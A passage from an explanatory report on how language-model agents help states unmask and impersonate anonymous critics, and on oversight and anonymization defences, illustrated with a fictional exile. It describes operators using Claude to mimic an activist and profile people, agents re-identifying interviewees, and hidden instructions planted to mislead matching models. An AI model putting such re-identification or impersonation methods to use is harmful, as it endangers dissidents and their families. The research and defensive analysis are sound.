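Inspectors general, congressional committees and judges have a better claim to do the checking, but they would need records. Claude Gov already scores and records prompts, so logging is possible, but no one outside the unit that uses the system reads those records. A useful log would contain the prompt, the data searched, every name the model returned, the officer responsible and the legal reason given, and the unit would be unable to delete it. Contractors would have to keep the same log for models inside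 their products.

An inspector could check for misuse by reading only some of the logged searches. If a unit ran 10,000 searches a month and 50 were improper, an inspector who read 200 at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Looking first at searches that returned a name the officer hadn't typed would probably work better. The log would list unmasked people, so the inspector would also have to control who could open it.

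Most of this would need legislation, since an agency has little reason to impose it on itself and a company that asks for it can lose the customer. Congress could require a judge's approval for every unmasking, whatever the method. Contracts that allow "any lawful use" would then exclude unapproved unmasking of critics, and no company would have to negotiate an exception. Congress could also require a yearly public count of unmaskings and protect employees and companies that report a breach.

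## What changes for the people at risk, and how can they be protected?

A law requiring a judge's approval for every unmasking would protect critics in the country that passed it, but not Marta Velk, the fictional exile who blogs as Winter Pier, because no court oversees the Kestrian service. Her safety depends on whether the service thinks identifying her is worth the effort and on how much she has revealed about herself.

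### Cheaper surveillance or new targets

Jacob Klein of Anthropic thinks AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. The cases his company disclosed mostly support this view. In nearly all of them, Anthropic found state-aligned operators pursuing the same exiles and dissidents their governments had pursued for years. The opposing worry is that cheaper surveillance will lead governments to target people on whom no analyst would have spent even an afternoon.

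Cheaper searches could put little-known critics at risk, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an officer's search costs $75 in wages and produces a name one time in ten, so each name costs $750. If an agent does the same search for $3 with the same success rate, each name costs $30. A service willing to pay $1,000 to identify a famous critic would have searched anyway, and would save money by using the agent. A service willing to pay only $100 to identify someone with 200 followers would search only with the agent.

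That second effect appears only if the cost of searching was holding the service back. Officers still have to check the name and then question, threaten or arrest someone, and a model does little to speed that up. Some governments also went after minor critics without AI. *Democracies Are Scrambling to Respond as Transnational Repression Worsens*, from the US think tank CFR, reports that its author hears every week of Chinese, Indian, Saudi and other students in the United States and Britain who say embassy officers threatened them over mildly critical social media comments.

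The disclosed cases contain some evidence that surveillance is widening to include less prominent people. The Chinese files on religious figures included private citizens, one of them an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. The clearest example is Mali's Lakana 360, which reaches far beyond known opponents. No disclosed case shows a state using a model to unmask a minor anonymous critic, but providers could easily have missed one.

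Mali is also the best evidence that models help states with few engineers, since one consultant did the work of a team. But such states already had other options. Deibert (2026), who founded the Citizen Lab, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the lab's researchers had found governments in almost every region hacking exiles' phones since the late 2000s and early 2010s. A state can also get help from its neighbours. Kenya admitted its part in abducting the Ugandan opposition politician Kizza Besigye, according to *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* (2026). In January 2025 armed men in Nairobi briefly abducted Maria Sarungi Tsehai, an exiled critic of Tanzania's president, assaulted her and tried to get into her phone. Her movement blamed Tanzanian agents.

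Exiles may notice the biggest change, because distance and language used to protect them. In *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, Pundyk and colleagues at the Citizen Lab argue that AI can partly replace the linguists, analysts and engineers this work once required. The operator who approached people in Syria without knowing Arabic fits this argument. The researchers also point out that exile communities leave a lot of information on social media and organisations' websites, which a model can compile into reports on people's contacts, politics and whereabouts. They note that Anthropic's report does not show any of this reconnaissance leading to a physical attack.

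*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI is not a silver bullet for autocrats and has inherent weaknesses. One plausible example is the false matches that accumulate when few of the accounts belong to anyone in the pool of candidates.

Besides helping to unmask people, models can impersonate them. Anthropic banned accounts that it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know about the impersonation. They also scraped more than 500 channels to profile people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. A security service that seized a dissident's phone could impersonate its owner in the same way, so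 a familiar writing style no longer proves that a message comes from a friend.

### Fear and self-censorship

Surveillance can harm people who never learn of it by leading police to them, and the belief that someone is watching can silence people even when nobody is. Studies that don't separate these two effects make it hard to tell what cheaper surveillance would do.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) comes close to isolating the effect of believing that one is watched. Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Visits dropped at once, and the longer-term trend turned down as well. The agency had been running its programmes for years, so the main change that month was in what the public knew. Visits fell even though Wikipedia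 readers in a democracy had much less to fear than a dissident has. Other news could also have affected the numbers.

Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) tested how believing they are monitored affects people's willingness to speak. In an online experiment with about 250 Americans, some read a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity. Among those who thought such monitoring was justified, the reminder made people less willing to voice an opinion they believed to be unpopular. Participants reported what they would do, and they may act differently on a real account.

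Punishment may have a narrower effect than fear of surveillance. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel analysed more than 300 million tweets to study what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known critics. The prisoners mostly stopped criticising the government after their release, but their followers criticised it more, and other prominent critics carried on. The well-known critics used their own names, however. Followers who learned that police could also identify anonymous accounts might react differently.

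Most evidence from people whom states have threatened comes from interviews, such as those in which Citizen Lab researchers heard about self-censorship. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries. Half said that the authorities had interrogated or intimidated their relatives in China, often within hours of a protest abroad, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression*. Exiles learn from such threats that someone is watching them. Since the journalists chose people who had been targets of repression, the figure does not measure how common these threats are among exiles in general.

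A 2026 report on digital surveillance in Cuba gathered 200 testimonies. In 88% of them, the authorities had cited or criticised people's posts and messages when summoning, detaining or questioning them, according to Latinoamérica21's *The end of anonymity*. The figure shows how openly police use what they read, but it doesn't show how many Cubans have stopped posting, and people with such a story are more likely to testify. When police quote people's words back to them, those people learn that they are being watched. A language model can find those words in seconds, so a state that wants to silence critics could confront many more people in this way without arresting anyone.

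Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* describes self-censorship as becoming normal among people who fear being watched. Researchers could estimate how much of it is caused by language models by adapting Penney's before-and-after method, comparing people's posts before and after they learn that models can unmask them.

Counts of repression can't isolate the effect of AI either. Freedom House, a US organisation that tracks political freedom, found that 48 governments had physically targeted people in 103 other countries between 2014 and 2024, according to *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025). The number of incidents has grown every year since Freedom House first published data in 2021. That growth began before language models could run investigations, and better reporting may explain part of it. The count also leaves out threats by message and pressure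 on relatives. The CFR author estimates, from conversations with targets, that at least ten cases go unreported for each one reported.

### What platforms can do

Latinoamérica21 lists measures platforms could take, including limiting access to user data through programming interfaces, detecting automated scraping and restricting large exports. The article gives no evidence of how well these measures work, but simple arithmetic suggests whom they would help.

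Limits on how many posts each login can read would mostly protect minor critics, the people whom cheap searches would newly put at risk. A service that wanted to read 100,000 accounts with 600 posts each would have to collect 60 million posts. If the platform let each login read 1,000 posts a day, this would take eight months with 250 fake accounts, about as many as the vendor S2T was preparing. But a single login could read all of Winter Pier in a day. The limits also can't remove archives that others have already copied, and they hinder researchers who use the same access to study state propaganda.

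Platforms can also keep less information about who their users are. Ali Alzabarah, the Saudi recruit at Twitter, looked up a user who had once logged in without encryption 12 days earlier. If Twitter had deleted login addresses after a week, he could not have found the address from that login. Deleting these records would also hamper police tracing a real threat. It protects people from subpoenas, insiders and hackers, but not from an agent that identifies them through public posts, because the agent doesn't need login records.

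A platform could make linkage harder by keeping clues from building up under one name. For example, a forum might give each user a new name in every discussion. Google broke up the search data in a similar way, and a team could find few people in it.

Separate pieces of a person's writing can sometimes be linked, though. Pham and colleagues tried to group anonymous chatbot conversations by author. They scored the groups from 0 to 1 by how complete they were and how free of other people's conversations. Their methods scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for crude baselines such as random grouping. A critic who changed names constantly would also lose the followers and reputation that make an account worth reading.

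People at risk could get warnings earlier than they do now. A platform that detects someone copying an account's entire history could tell the owner, even without knowing the owner's name. It could also flag an identifying phrase before the user posts it. Wen and Li trained a small open-weight model to find such phrases by showing it which details had led agents to the right person. The model marked 2.7% of the text in their AgentDoxx interviews, and deleting those passages cut the agents' average accuracy from 75.1% to 35.1%. A model of that size could run on a user's own computer, so the draft would not have to leave it. Wen and Li have not yet tested the model on other kinds of people or writing.

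### Removing clues from text

Most organisations that publish sensitive text first use software to find and mask names, places and dates. In the 143 AgentDoxx interviews that Wen and Li used to test defences, masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, and at least one model could still identify the speaker in 85.3% of them. The clues were in ordinary phrases that the software wasn't designed to detect, such as a job described alongside a project and a span of years.

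Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better. Average accuracy fell to 34.2%, and no model identified the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews, though Kimi K3 still identified 56.6% of the interviewees. Some models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and relied on the remaining details. False details can also endanger someone else. If Marta falsely wrote that she used to work for the railways, the Kestrian service might arrest a former railway engineer who lives in Lindhaven.

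A more thorough method uses an attacking agent to decide what to remove. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 53 of the real interviews that Anthropic had published, all of which an agent had already linked to a person or a few people. Their system, AURA, works in three steps:

- A model with web search looks for details that could identify the speaker, beyond an existing list of eight such as age, job and place of birth.
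- A model rewrites the interview repeatedly until another can no longer infer those details, which shows which passages need to change.
- The system drafts several replacements for those passages and picks the version that reveals least. If two versions are equally safe, it picks the one that keeps more of the content.

Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers. The table gives the lowest and highest number of speakers they identified, and the share of the interviews' useful content that survived. That share is measured by whether a model could still recover facts about the speakers' backgrounds together with what they said.

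| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, places and dates | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting, eight fixed details | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, with the search for further details | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

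Someone who asks a chatbot once to make a text anonymous gets limited protection. The detailed instructions did worse than the short one, probably because they also listed what the model should preserve. AURA offered the best balance but lost about a quarter of the content.

Li and colleagues do not claim that AURA will protect people against future models. They tested it against three attackers weaker than the best current models, each working from a single interview. They did not test it on three years of blog posts or against an attacker with a national ID database. AURA's first step would also send details about Marta to a search engine. If she ran the rewriting on her own computer but used a hosted model for the search, the provider would still see the draft with every clue in it.

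Rewriting texts to hide who wrote them gets harder the more someone writes. Pham and colleagues applied several tools to messages people had sent to an anonymous chatbot service. One changed the writing style, another replaced names and removed quirks such as emoji and catchphrases, and a third added hidden instructions meant to mislead the matching software. None meaningfully reduced the share of users the researchers could link to earlier conversations.

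Part of the reason is that a single linked conversation exposes the user. If a tool has a 95% chance of hiding each conversation, independently of the others, a programmer with 27 conversations, the average in one of the study's datasets, would still have a 75% chance of at least one being linked to them. The tools also left the subject matter, which the matching relied on, largely intact. The attacker in this study was a chatbot provider with records of known customers, so the result applies to a police force only if the police have a similar collection of a suspect's writing.

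### What someone at risk can do

Choosing an unrevealing account name is easy but protects very little. The number and rarity of the details in the posts matter more. In a pool of 50,000 people, five independent details, each shared by one person in ten, are usually enough to single someone out, and so are two independent details, each shared by one person in 250. Marta could therefore mention the Lindhaven weather fairly often but should never mention the puppet festival.

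She can also remove details from her public profile that match what she posts anonymously. If she takes down the photo of the festival's volunteers before the service copies it, Winter Pier's remark about the festival will be much harder to connect to her. She will still appear in state registers and in the messages on a friend's phone, though setting private chats to delete themselves reduces what police would find there.

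Old posts remain a risk because an investigator can combine them with new ones. When Pham and colleagues withheld the most recent part of people's histories, matching got worse but was still far better than guessing. Deleting old posts early is worthwhile because it helps against anyone who has not yet collected them. No experiment described here measured how much deletion protects people.

A second account helps only if its content is different too. Reddit tests by Lermen and colleagues support this, since people were harder to identify when two sets of their posts had little subject matter in common than when the sets were a year apart. Marta's new account would need different subjects as well as a different name, and she should not tell her old readers about it or register both accounts with the same phone number.

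This advice conflicts with the blog's purpose. Readers believe Winter Pier's account of corruption at the Waterworks partly because the author clearly worked there. If Marta removes every sign of that, the blog becomes safer but less convincing. She could instead give her evidence to a newspaper or human rights group to check and publish under its own name. Several critics could also share one account, so that the clues in it fit no single person. Researchers have yet to test how well shared accounts resist linkage, and each extra author is another person the police could arrest or bribe.

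If these precautions fail, an exile needs help from the country where they live. Deibert argues that governments should treat transnational repression as a human rights issue. When they treat it as foreign interference, security agencies take charge and work in secret, which may make it harder to help the victims. But even a government that protects Marta well can't protect her mother in Kestria, so exiles with family at home also depend on anonymity to protect their relatives.
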